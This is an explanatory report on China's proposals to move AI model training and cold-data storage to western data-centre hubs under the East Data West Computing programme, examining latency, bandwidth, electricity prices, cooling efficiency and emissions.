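# China's "East Data West Training" and "East Data West Storage" proposals

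## What the proposals say and where they came from

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government programme, begun in February 2022, to steer computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to data centres in the west, where land and electricity are more plentiful. Two proposals modelled on its name narrow the programme to particular kinds of work. Under East Data West Training (东数西训), developers in the east would train their AI models in western data centres. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, before the finished model is used to answer requests (inference). Under East Data West Storage (东数西存), eastern organisations would keep their rarely used data, mostly archives and backups, in the west.

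Most data centre users were in the east. According to 环球网's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023), about 80% of the data centres then in use were in the provinces and cities that host China's internet backbone nodes and in the big cities around them, where land, power and upkeep cost more. The west had more space, renewable energy and a climate that makes cooling easier.

Western China also had unused data centre capacity. Construction started early in Guizhou, a mountainous south-western province, where China Telecom began building in October 2013 and the other two state operators broke ground two months later (天眼新闻, *聚焦2026数博会｜东数西算，贵州算明白了三件事*, 2026). Yet by the spring of 2022, data centre operators in the west had put servers in fewer than half of their racks, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022) reported. Empty racks waste energy as well as money. The same newspaper put a western data centre's PUE (its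 total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment) at 1.5 to 1.6 when half the racks are full, and at about 1.3 when 65% are.

Officials stated this motive openly. In an interview for *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022), Wang Jiandong (王建冬), a planning official at the State Information Center, called filling western racks one of the programme's starting points. He also wanted eastern and western cities to share the GDP and tax revenue that relocated work would bring. Groenewegen-Lau, in *Oceans of data lift all boats*, describes the building programme as Beijing's way of spreading the benefits of the digital economy beyond the coast, and gives the example of Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia that moved wolfberry and watermelon farmers to make way for an industrial park. The park was meant to help raise the province's total from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025.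 To fill that many racks, western governments needed work that eastern companies would be willing to send away, and training and storage were the obvious candidates.

### The hubs and the official division of work

The policy groundwork dates from May 2021, when four national bodies issued a plan for a network of computing hubs. They were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the top economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Energy Administration. Officials announced the start of construction the same month at the opening of Guizhou's annual big data fair. The NDRC announced the full launch on 17 February 2022 and promised hundreds of billions of yuan in investment a year, according to Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022).

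The planners designated eight hubs (枢纽节点), and within them ten clusters where the large data centres are supposed to stand.

| Hub | Clusters | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Large local demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone; Wuhu | Large local demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Large local demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Large local demand |
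| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Non-real-time work for the whole country |

Chengdu-Chongqing is in the west, but the planners grouped it with the three eastern hubs because it has so many users of its own. For training and storage, the "western hubs" are therefore the last four in the table.

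The 2021 plan divided work between east and west by response time. The agencies assigned the country's non-real-time demand to the four western hubs, giving background processing, offline analysis, and storage and backup as examples. The NDRC repeated the principle in a question-and-answer document at the launch. Datacenter Forum's *China's massive datacenter relocation to cooler regions with ample renewable energy* reported the commission as saying that work sensitive to latency (the delay before data sent over a network arrives) should stay in the east, and other work could go west. The commission's examples of eastern work included securities trading, telemedicine and AI inference. Training was on neither list. Storage therefore had an official place in the west from the start, while training was included only by implication, because it doesn't need real-time responses.

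### What each slogan covers

*东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (罗, 张 and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed working account of western storage. The main contributors to this white paper were Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing, and the State Information Center. It describes East Data West Storage as a service for organisations whose own storage is filling up with data that has long-term value but is seldom opened. Under the older method of archiving such data in a public cloud, the cloud company posted a storage device to the customer, copied the data onto it, carried the device to its nearest network access point and sent the contents on from there.

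Their replacement is a network job for which the customer names the dataset and sets the capacity, price, bandwidth and expiry date. A scheduling platform finds a western data centre that meets these requirements and reserves a network channel. It copies the data across, preferably when the network is quiet, then frees the channel. It deletes the archive on the expiry date. Speeds on the order of gigabits a second are enough because nobody is waiting for the files.

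罗 and colleagues distinguish East Data West Storage from "data express" (数据快递), which runs over the same network but carries the large, often-updated datasets used for model training and supercomputing. Data express customers want the data at once, and the design speeds go up to terabits a second. Under this scheme, a company that sends a dataset west to train a model on it is not doing East Data West Storage.

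For the training proposal the white paper has its own name, "train west, infer east" (西训东推). The reasoning is that training needs a great deal of computing and little exchange with the outside, whereas inference has to answer users quickly. A developer submits both jobs together and can ask for western machines for the training. The platform looks for the cheapest western centre with suitable chips, copies the dataset and the starting model there, and runs the job. It then deletes the dataset and distributes the finished model to sites near the eastern users. This is a fuller idea than the slogan 东数西训, which covers only the outward journey: the model has to come back east to be useful. (Splitting one training job across several distant centres is another matter, and the white paper gives it a separate chapter.)

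These proposals are designs. The white paper grew out of its writers' own project, a network that links the eight hubs at 400 gigabits a second, and describes how jobs should run on it. It is good evidence of what the proposals mean to engineers, but not of whether anyone has adopted them.

East Data West Backup (东数西备) is a related but separate slogan. It means keeping a second copy of data in the west, from which an organisation can recover if its eastern system fails. 天眼新闻 noted that Guizhou hosts several such facilities, including a backup centre for the national market regulator and a disaster-recovery centre for the Ministry of Water Resources. Unlike an archive, which may be the only copy of data no longer in use, a backup duplicates data that is still in use. In practice writers blur this distinction, and 罗 and colleagues themselves include backups among the jobs for East Data West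 Storage.

East Data West Rendering (东数西渲) concerns film and animation, where rendering is the computation that turns a digital scene into finished frames. As with training, a studio sends off a large job and waits for a file, but rendering doesn't require an AI model. *经济观察｜算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (向, 2026) reports that more than 160 films, including *Ne Zha 2* and *The Wandering Earth 2*, had effects rendered on machines in Guizhou. The article also credits Guizhou with supporting the training of Huawei's Pangu, Kimi and DeepSeek models, but doesn't say how much of the training took place there.

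### Who argued for them first

Model training was added to the work proposed for the west within about two months of the launch. On 21 April 2022 Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a data-centre industry conference that the west should concentrate on "cold" data, which is not accessed very often. Wu said cold data makes up 80% of all data. 中国电子报 printed Wu's list of cold work, which included model training, rendering, data labelling and cleaning, log analysis, bioinformatics, financial backups, medical images that hospitals must keep by law, and disaster-recovery centres. Hot work, for the east, included inference, video calls, live streaming and telemedicine.

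The list uses "cold" for two different kinds of data. A bank's three-year-old records are cold in the ordinary sense, because hardly anyone reads them, but machines read a training dataset constantly while the job is running. Training suits the west because no user is waiting for the answer, regardless of how often the data is read. The 80% figure, for which the newspaper gave no source, is therefore some indication of the potential market for western storage, but it can't be used to estimate the share of computing that could move. Wu added that the categories shift with time, since today's hot data turns cold within months.

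Wu argued for western storage on the basis of cost. Keeping rarely used data on tape would cut storage costs by 73% compared with disk. But Wu doubted that storage and computing alone could support a western industry. Both require heavy investment and bring slow returns, and Wu thought a region that attracts data centres only with subsidised electricity and cheap land would struggle to sustain this. Wu advised also developing data preparation, a labour-intensive business in which people still did 70% of the work by hand.

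A month later He Baohong (何宝宏), head of the cloud computing and big data institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under MIIT, argued for the storage slogan by name. *算力网络的存与算* (宋, 2022), an article on the storage industry, quotes He Baohong as calling 东数西存 (East Data West Storage) and 东数西备 (East Data West Backup) an important part of East Data West Computing. The argument was that eastern data sent west for processing has to be stored there. He Baohong considered western storage especially worthwhile for work that tolerates delay, such as web applications, big data analysis and AI training. Backup and archiving followed as a further opportunity.

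东数西存 already had a wider meaning in 2022 than the one 罗 and colleagues later gave it. He Baohong used it mainly for storage that supports computing in the west, which could include data in daily use, while the 2025 white paper uses it for storing data that people have stopped using. A training dataset stored beside a cluster of AI chips in Guizhou would therefore count as progress on 东数西存 only under the 2022 meaning. The commercial setting of the 2022 remarks also matters, because the article presented the slogans as a growth opportunity for Chinese makers of storage equipment and quoted executives from Huawei and Alibaba, which both sold storage.

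It is not known who coined the phrase 东数西训. Wu included the idea in his list of April 2022 but called it cold data processing, and He Baohong mentioned training only as a reason for storage. The 2025 white paper has a long chapter on this arrangement but uses the term 西训东推 instead. This suggests that 东数西训 is an informal label rather than a formal proposal from a particular person or organization.

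The closest identifiable proposal in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body, is more general and does not call for East Data West Training itself. In March 2026 one of the body's members, Lian Yuming, called for recalibrating East Data West Computing and for a "classified computing system", according to China Daily's *Call to optimize computing power network* (2026). "Classified" here presumably means sorted by type, which is similar to sending training to one place and inference to another.

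### What the national documents commit to

No national policy document is known to use either 东数西训 or 东数西存. Only the umbrella slogan, 东数西算, has official standing, and under it the central government has mostly planned and encouraged. In 2022, 中国电子报 described the method as planning plus guidance, in which the state decides where the hubs and clusters are and then has to persuade companies to build there.

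The four agencies that issued the 2021 hub plan set the hubs' locations and named storage and backup, but not training, as work for the west. Eastern companies could still keep their archives in the east.

In October 2023 MIIT and five other bodies followed with the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. It set yearly targets up to 2025, when the country was to have more than 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity (an EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second) and more than 1,800 exabytes of storage. The plan put particular emphasis on capacity for AI, which officials call "intelligent computing" (智算). This gave hubs a reason to build for training. But the headline targets were national totals, so a province could help meet them with machines that served nobody in the east.

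The NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other authorities issued the document closest to the subject that December. In its title, they commit to "deepening" East Data West Computing and speeding up a national integrated computing network, according to China Daily's *每日一词|国家算力网 national computing power network* (2023). Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) gave the main deadline as the end of 2025, when a first version of the whole system should be in place. The agencies also had to ensure that at least 80% of the power for the hubs' computing centres came from green sources, according to SCMP's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. These "implementation opinions" (实施意见) are instructions from the central government to ministries and local governments. Under them, officials face pressure to fill the hubs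 and must find the customers themselves.

Much of the December text concerns the network between the hubs. 罗 and colleagues point to its repeated calls to coordinate computing with network capacity, and present their own platform as a response. A later action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, builds on both 2023 documents and extends the effort to connect computing resources. It calls for common standards by 2026, so that customers can use machines belonging to different owners in different regions, and for standardised connection of public computing resources across the country by 2028. The plan includes storage among the services to be linked. If the standards work, customers will be able to move a training job or an archive west more easily, but they will still decide whether to do so.

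The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps East Data West Computing at the highest level of Chinese planning. In the wording 向 reports, the state will push the programme further and build a multi-level system of computing facilities along with the national network. A companion plan for the telecommunications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. Neither passage separates training from inference, or eastern from western capacity.

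Meanwhile, the vocabulary has shifted to the token (词元), the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes and the unit in which companies sell access to their models. Tokens were the theme of Guizhou's big data fair in August 2026. Chongqing's June 2026 scheme to draw on computing in Xinjiang aims for low-cost "token factories" (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026). 梁 and 张's *陇东黄土地有了“词元工厂”* (2026), a December report from the Qingyang cluster, uses the umbrella slogan and the same factory metaphor, but neither 东数西训 nor 东数西存. Selling tokens means selling inference, which the 2022 planners had assigned to the east.

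## Which computing work can be done far from its users

The 2022 planners sorted work by how quickly it has to respond, and the case for training in the west depends on that sorting. The argument has three premises:

- Training serves no waiting user, so a few extra milliseconds between developer and machine do no harm.
- The chips in a training job exchange huge amounts of data, but only with each other, inside one cluster.
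- The developer can send the training data west before the job starts.

If these conditions hold, distance matters little and the developer can choose the cheapest site. They hold well for a job that runs entirely at one western site, but much less well when engineers split a job between distant sites.

### Training at one western site

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so 2,000 km of cable adds roughly 10 ms each way. 贵州日报 (2026), in *算力向西 活力奔涌*, puts the delay from Guizhou at 6 ms to Chengdu-Chongqing and 10 ms to the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong. 经济日报 (2023) gives nearly the same numbers. Neither newspaper says whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. Guangzhou is less than 800 km from Guiyang in a straight line, a distance light covers in about 4 ms in fibre, so the 10 ms is either a round trip or includes cable detours and switching time.

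The December 2023 plan set a latency target of 20 ms across the hubs by the end of 2025, initially in demonstration areas, along with targets of 1 ms within a city and 5 ms within a region (China Daily). But CAICT's 2023 white paper, *中国综合算力评价白皮书*, put the one-way delay between hubs below 20 ms at the end of 2022. If the target is also one-way, the network had met it before the plan came out. In any case, a developer in Shanghai who starts a job in Gansu, reads its logs and occasionally changes a setting won't notice a 20 ms delay.

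The traffic between the chips is far more demanding. *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhai, Cao et al., 2024), written from inside Alibaba Cloud, describes a repeating cycle in which all the chips compute and then all synchronise their results. The traffic comes in bursts of up to 400 gigabits a second (Gbps) per chip. A server with eight chips can therefore send 3,200 Gbps, eight times the capacity of the 400 Gbps network that links the hubs.

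All of that traffic can stay inside one building if the building is big enough. Alibaba's design joined 15,000 chips in one unit, and as of 2024 Zhai and colleagues had seen no single job that needed more than 10,000. A fault in the local network does threaten such a job, because every chip waits for the others. Customers typically saved their progress only every two to four hours, so one broken switch could waste hours of work, which might cost $30,000 on 3,000 chips. That risk is the same for a developer 2,000 km away as for one next door.

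Sending the data ahead takes longer. The transfer time is the size of the dataset in bits divided by the speed of the line. These are the times for a line that runs at full speed throughout.

| What the developer sends | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, a trillion parameters at 16 bits (2 TB) | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Text corpus (60 TB) | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 20 minutes |
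| Video or driving data (1 PB) | 93 days | 9 days | 5.6 hours |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, since many customers share a 400 Gbps trunk line. Even so, sending text is practical, because thirteen hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks. Sending a petabyte of video takes some planning, and driving the disks across the country would be quicker than using a 1 Gbps line. Organisations do ship training data this way, sometimes in whole storage cabinets, though 罗 and colleagues warn that the journey can damage the data.

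Long lines also tend to run below their rated speed. The sender has to keep transmitting while it waits for confirmation that earlier data arrived. Over 5,000 km, confirmation takes about 50 ms to come back, and in that time a sender running at 70 Gbps transmits more than 400 MB. A few lost packets can force it to slow down or resend much of that data.

China Mobile has tested a protocol meant to solve this problem. It moved data over 5,000 km at 70 Gbps, according to 中国电子报 (2025), which did not report how long that rate was sustained. At 70 Gbps, a petabyte takes about 32 hours to transfer. If CAICT's 20 ms ceiling is right, the test covered a greater distance than the programme needs, since no route between hubs is longer than about 4,000 km. The official action plan on connecting computing resources includes bringing such protocols into general use among its goals for 2026.

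Some datasets keep growing while the job runs. For these, 罗 and colleagues propose starting the job immediately and copying new data across as it appears. This works as long as the network connection can transfer data faster than the customer produces it.

### Splitting one job between distant sites

A developer may need more chips than any one site has free. In *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a second white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) write that export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, domestic makers sell many incompatible designs, and local governments have spread the chips over separate projects. They propose joining several centres for one job, which sends traffic across the country that would otherwise stay in one building.

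How much this slows training depends on how the engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange gradients, the adjustments computed for every parameter. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits, the gradients come to 2 TB, which takes 40 seconds to send at 400 Gbps. A delay of 10 ms adds little to that, so the main constraint is the link's capacity. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle two-thirds of the time.

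Engineers can shorten the 40 seconds by synchronising less often. If the sites exchange gradients only at every hundredth step, the average delay falls to 0.4 seconds a step. Engineers can also compress the gradients. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts each exchange to 10 seconds. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and rounded gradients are less accurate, so the model may need more steps or turn out slightly worse. According to 周 and colleagues, it was common before large language models to combine compression with letting sites continue without waiting for one another.

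For large models, 周 and colleagues use pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the site that holds the next ones. They estimate that this needs tens of gigabits a second, compared with hundreds for data parallelism in a cluster of a thousand chips. Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside a single layer, needs a response within microseconds. A 2,000 km line cannot provide that, because its delay is 10 ms, or 10,000 microseconds. They therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server and data parallelism inside a site, and send only the pipeline traffic over the long line. They also reorder the schedule so that the chips work on one batch while the results of another are still travelling.

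One test used a language model with 101 billion parameters and 24 Nvidia H20 chips. The model ran first in one cluster, then across two clusters with more than 2,000 km of fibre between them.

| Set-up | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, sending while computing | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, other traffic on the line | 171.1 | 35% |
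| Two sites, other traffic but guaranteed service | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, line limited to 0.4 Gbps | 185.3 | 33% |

With more training examples in each step (128 instead of 30), the split job reached 98% of single-site speed, because the chips spent a larger share of each step computing. The losses were so small because the pipeline sent only about 8 GB between the sites at each step, compared with about 200 GB for a full exchange of gradients. Both figures are rough calculations from the test's settings. The bad results came from congestion on one line and low bandwidth on another, not from cable length.

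Still, a 24-chip job is very small. Traffic grows with the number of parallel pipelines, and forty of them at 10 Gbps each would fill a 400 Gbps link. Shanghai AI Laboratory, with China Telecom and China Unicom, went further in some respects and announced training on mixed chips over 1,500 km, but 周 and colleagues complain that such announcements include few details.

They also don't expect the biggest developers to want to split work across distant sites. These developers look for matching sites in the same city and use no more than three. Long-distance splitting makes some use of scattered chips that already exist, but it gives nobody a reason to build in the west.

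### Private data, reinforcement learning and inference

Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, seems well suited to a distant site, but companies are reluctant to rent public cloud capacity for it. 周 and colleagues describe a typical job as using a few dozen chips for three days, and a 1 Gbps line can deliver a 1 TB dataset in a little over two hours. Companies hold back because they don't want their data to leave the company, lack the network to move it and don't trust the cloud provider's machines. After DeepSeek released its models openly in early 2025, many companies instead bought self-contained machines for their own premises, which can usually run a model but not train one. Only the network problem depends on distance, and a better line would fix it; the other two objections would also apply to a rented data centre nearby.

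Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference. The model generates large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the training process then adjusts the model towards the better ones. Much of the work is therefore inference, but the answers go to another program, which can run in the same western cluster. When it does, distance from users matters no more than in other training.

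Distance matters somewhat more if a second site generates the answers. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 GB, which takes half a minute to send at 10 Gbps. But the second site also needs each new version of the model, and 2 TB takes 27 minutes at that speed, so it will often use an old one. If the model trains by using live software in the east, every action also requires a network round trip. 周 and colleagues did not test any of these cases.

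Experts disagree about whether ordinary inference can be done far from users. 科创板日报 (2026) interviewed two of them in *训练西迁、推理东沉 中国算力新版图正在形成*. Ji Xinhua, who heads the cloud company UCloud, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) are limited mainly by scarce computing, not latency. People accept a wait of several seconds for an image and tens of seconds for a video. Ji also argued against spreading chips over many small sites near users, because even at 70% or 80% utilisation, the idle capacity is in fragments too small for other jobs to use.

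Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide, thinks training is moving west while inference moves east, where most of the demand is. Wang expects large inference clusters to appear around Beijing, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area.

Both companies sell computing capacity, and both have data centres in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. Ji has the more obvious interest, since UCloud's site there has room for about 12,000 racks and serves inference as well as training. But Ji's position holds for a good deal of work, because a 20 ms round trip adds less than 1% to an answer that takes three seconds. An agent that calls a model fifty times in a row loses one second in a task that may last minutes. Spoken conversation, robot control and code suggestions that appear as a programmer types need much faster responses, so Wang's forecast of where computing will be located makes sense for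 them. Wang's stated reason, however, was the location of customers rather than a measured delay, so the forecast could come true even if most of those customers would never notice the distance.

In March 2026 通信产业报 (Communications Weekly), a newspaper under MIIT, named latency as one of three bottlenecks for the whole programme. Irene and Nick's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* quotes the newspaper's finding that "many eastern enterprises balk at migrating their computing workloads westward". The quotation doesn't specify which workloads.

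The objection applies most strongly to ordinary business software. If a program in Shanghai makes a hundred database queries, each of which depends on the last, the total wait is a tenth of a second when the database is in the same city, at 1 ms a query. When the database is 2,000 km away, the wait is two seconds, and users will complain. The objection also applies to inference that needs fast responses, but not to training jobs or archives.

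Training may still have to stay in the east if it shares hardware with inference. 罗 and colleagues note that companies usually run both on the same cluster, or even in a single machine. A company that does so has to put the cluster where its inference has to run.

### Backups and archives

Delay matters even less for archives than for training. A company that archives 10 TB a day can send each day's data in a little over two hours at 10 Gbps. At 1 Gbps, the same transfer takes 22 hours, which leaves almost no slack.

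A backup that must include every change has to be close to the original. A payment system that must not lose a single transaction confirms each change at two sites before it moves on, and if the sites were 2,000 km apart, each change would wait 20 ms. A western backup will normally lag a little behind the original, so its owner must be able to accept losing the last few seconds or minutes of data if the original fails.

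Retrieving backup data from the west is harder than sending it there. A company can spread its uploads over months, but after a failure it may need everything at once, and transferring a petabyte at 10 Gbps takes nine days. If the business has to be running again within hours, it needs either a second, recent copy in the east or machines beside the western backup that can take over, and both options reduce the savings.

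Transfer fees have a similar effect, because the owner pays them each time they read the data. Suppose western storage saves *s* yuan per terabyte per month, and bringing a terabyte back costs *f* yuan. Leaving aside the cost of the first upload, an archive that its owner reads in full once a year is worth moving only if *f* is less than 12*s*. If the owner reads it every month, *f* must be less than *s*. In the December 2023 plan, officials promised to cut network fees between hubs substantially by the end of 2025, so they evidently thought the fees were too high.

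Data-security rules can determine where computing is done, regardless of price. 罗 and colleagues point out that some cloud customers must keep their data in a particular region for legal or security reasons. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, told 经济日报 that long-distance transfer and remote storage both carry considerable risks, though his company profits from such concerns. Encryption removes part of the risk for an archive, since the owner can encrypt the files before sending them and keep the key in the east. It helps less with training data, which machines in the west normally have to decrypt before using.

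## Cheap western power and what it saves

Even if a training job runs just as well at a distant site, the developer needs a reason to send it there, and the usual reason is electricity. Supporters of the western hubs argue that training should go west because electricity is a large share of a data centre's costs and western power is cheaper and cleaner. They also say the cold air makes cooling easier.

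### The price of a kilowatt-hour

Wang Zhaoyang, the Alibaba Cloud executive who expects training to move west, told 科创板日报 that price was the main reason for choosing Ulanqab. Wang said power there costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 yuan in most of east and south China. Wang estimated that electricity for a 1 GW data centre costs 5 billion yuan a year less in Ulanqab than in the east.

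At full load, 1 GW uses 8.76 billion kWh a year, so the claim is true only if the price gap is 0.57 yuan per kWh, almost the largest gap possible with Wang's prices. Data centres also run below full load in practice. Aqib Zakaria assumes an average load of 60% in *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a ChinaTalk comparison of data centre costs.

| Price gap per kWh | Saved a year at full load | Saved a year at 60% load |
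|---|---|---|
| 0.25 yuan (smallest) | 2.2 billion yuan | 1.3 billion yuan |
| 0.415 yuan (middle of both ranges) | 3.6 billion yuan | 2.2 billion yuan |
| 0.58 yuan (largest) | 5.1 billion yuan | 3.0 billion yuan |

Wang may have meant 1 GW of computing equipment, with cooling on top. At a PUE of 1.2, such a site would use 10.5 billion kWh a year, and a price gap of 0.48 yuan per kWh would be enough to save 5 billion yuan. Even then, the 5 billion figure applies to a busy site that would otherwise have been in an expensive part of the east.

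Part of the gap comes from subsidies. *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the hubs for Tsinghua University and a research centre in Horinger, found that electricity cost 0.32 yuan in Horinger, the lowest price in the country, and 0.345 yuan in Zhongwei at the end of 2023. Local governments were supporting both prices. More recently, Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* relayed a Financial Times report of subsidies that halve some power bills for users of Chinese chips. Subsidies save the company money, but somebody else pays for them and they can end.

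Zhao, Fan and Han report in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that a new wind and solar project in Zhongwei will supply data centres at 0.36 yuan, about 20% below the local average. That puts the average, a rough guide to the price without special arrangements, at about 0.45 yuan, only 0.15 yuan below the cheapest eastern power in Wang's figures.

### Cold air and clean power

Western clusters cool their machines efficiently. 李 and colleagues give an average PUE of 1.21 for Horinger and Ulanqab, 1.25 for Zhongwei and 1.3 for Gui'an. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *The “Eastern Data and Western Computing” Initiative in China*, put the national average at 1.49. For the same computing, a centre at 1.21 uses 19% less electricity than one at 1.49.

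But the national average includes old data centres, some with a PUE above 1.8, and anyone planning a training cluster is choosing between new ones. Data centres in Zhangbei county, Hebei, which is part of an eastern hub, had a PUE of about 1.2 in the Tsinghua survey. The county's average temperature is 2.6°C, colder than Horinger's 5.4°C. Even in Chongqing, where summers are hot, the target for new data centres is 1.25 in 2026 and 1.2 in 2027, according to 重庆市人民政府办公厅. If a new eastern data centre reaches 1.25, moving its work to Horinger saves about 3% of the electricity.

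The claim that western power is cleaner is weaker still in the north. At the end of 2023, renewables supplied only 20% of the electricity on the grid that serves Horinger and Ulanqab, and 23% on Zhongwei's grid. Data centres used a greener mix than their grids because they bought green power or built their own plants. 李 and colleagues put the green share of their electricity at 47% in Horinger and Ulanqab and 30% in Zhongwei. Zhongwei's computing park had passed 65% by 2025, 环球网 reported. Alibaba's Ulanqab site is at about 45%.

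These percentages don't show how much coal the data centres displace. If a wind farm would have sold its output anyway, a green contract only changes who can claim the power. The clearest gain comes when a data centre uses power that the grid would otherwise have wasted. A slightly larger share of wind and solar power went unused in 2025 than in 2024. Dagong Credit, a ratings company, reports that China used 94.3% of its available wind power and 94.8% of its solar power in 2025, down from 95.9% and 96.8% in 2024.

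### Seventy per cent or five per cent

The NDRC justified the programme partly by saying that electricity can be 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Irene and Nick call the energy advantages "overblown", citing Zakaria's estimate that electricity is about 5% of the total cost of an AI data centre over three years. Zakaria's example is a 400 MW site in China with either Huawei machines or Nvidia's H200 chips. The two percentages are compatible because the first is a share of operating costs and the second is a share of total cost.

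| Cost over three years | Huawei machines | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Electricity's share of the total | 5% | 2% |

Operating costs leave out construction and hardware. If $350 million of electricity is 70% of operating costs, those costs come to $500 million. The building and the Huawei machines add $6.6 billion, bringing the total to $7.1 billion, of which electricity is 5%. This calculation charges the entire building to three years, although buildings last much longer. Spreading the construction cost over twelve years raises electricity's share to about 7%.

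Zakaria's site uses about 6.3 billion kWh in three years. At Wang's prices, a western location saves 1.6 to 3.7 billion yuan, or roughly $230 million to $540 million at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. That is between 3% and 8% of the total cost, but the site keeps this saving only if it works nearly as well as an eastern one. Averaged over three years, the Huawei machines cost about $158,000 an hour whether or not they are busy, while the middle price gap saves about $15,000 an hour, so each hour the whole cluster stands idle cancels the savings from nearly eleven hours of cheaper power.

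The case for cheap power weakens as chips get more expensive. Chinese chips restore some of that case because they use more electricity for the same work. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW site full of Nvidia H200s would train about 1.8 times as fast as one full of Huawei machines, so the same training run would use about 1.8 times as much electricity on Huawei machines. A developer who cannot buy Nvidia chips therefore has more reason to look for cheap power.

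Network fees also reduce the saving. Zhao and colleagues warn that the model fails if a company saves a dollar on western electricity but spends two on bandwidth. The figures are hypothetical, and the risk is greater for work that moves data constantly than for a training run that receives its dataset once.

### Power that the east may not have

In March 2026, a chart that put electricity at 5% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre caused an argument in China. Some readers thought it disproved the country's energy advantage in AI. Sina Finance replied that cost share is the wrong measure, because a data centre without enough reliable power has a problem whatever electricity costs.

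China as a whole has enough electricity. Computing used 196 billion kWh in 2025, or 1.9% of national consumption, according to Zhao and colleagues. CAICT expects that to reach 500 billion kWh by 2030, and perhaps 700 billion if AI grows explosively. The difficulty is supplying power locally, because a large data centre can be finished in 8 to 24 months, while a conventional substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. Wang also listed power among the bottlenecks that had followed the shortage of chips. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants’ Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) reported that operators were having trouble finding reliable, cheaper electricity that also met their green targets, and suggested that the west could help if companies were willing to go there.

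Permission to build is also scarce, and the price gap hardly matters to a company that cannot get an energy quota or a grid connection near Shanghai. The central government's 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, gave the hub clusters priority for large new sites and backed moving non-real-time computing to the western hubs. Ulanqab helps data-centre companies apply for energy quotas outside the usual local limits and gives priority to their requests for land.

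This could push training west even if electricity were a trivial part of the cost. But the limits apply in the west too. The same 2024 plan says that, in principle, a city whose established data centres are less than half full should not plan more large ones. In Gui'an, the power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. It is also unclear how many eastern training projects the rules have stopped.

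### Two estimates of the whole programme

*Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*, a 2025 study by Zhang, Li and Wang in *Applied Energy*, compares moving electricity east with moving computing west along three routes that existing power lines follow. In the baseline, eastern data centres run on western electricity, some of which is lost in transmission. In the alternative, up to half of the computing moves to the western end of the line and only data travels.

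The study simulated a standard cooling system in each city through a typical year's weather. When it is cold enough outside to switch off the chillers, the system delivers about 11 units of cooling per unit of electricity, compared with 3 to 5 when the chillers run. The study then added line losses, the energy needed to send the data, each grid's emissions, and the costs. These are the annual results when half the work moves over existing networks.

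| Route | Cooling per unit of electricity, east to west | Energy saved | Grid emissions per kWh, east to west | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Inner Mongolia | 8.17 to 9.06 | 695 GWh (9.8%) | 661 g to 917 g | +1.16 million tonnes (24.9%) |
| Guangzhou–Guizhou | 5.75 to 7.08 | 942 GWh (12.5%) | Nearly equal | −0.36 million tonnes (10.7%) |
| Shanghai–Sichuan | 7.05 to 6.75 | 320 GWh (4.8%) | 532 g to 112 g | −2.80 million tonnes (79.6%) |

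All three routes save energy. Cooling servers takes more energy in Sichuan than in Shanghai, but the avoided line losses more than offset this. Sending the data takes so little energy that it barely affects the results, and new dedicated fibre improves them only slightly.

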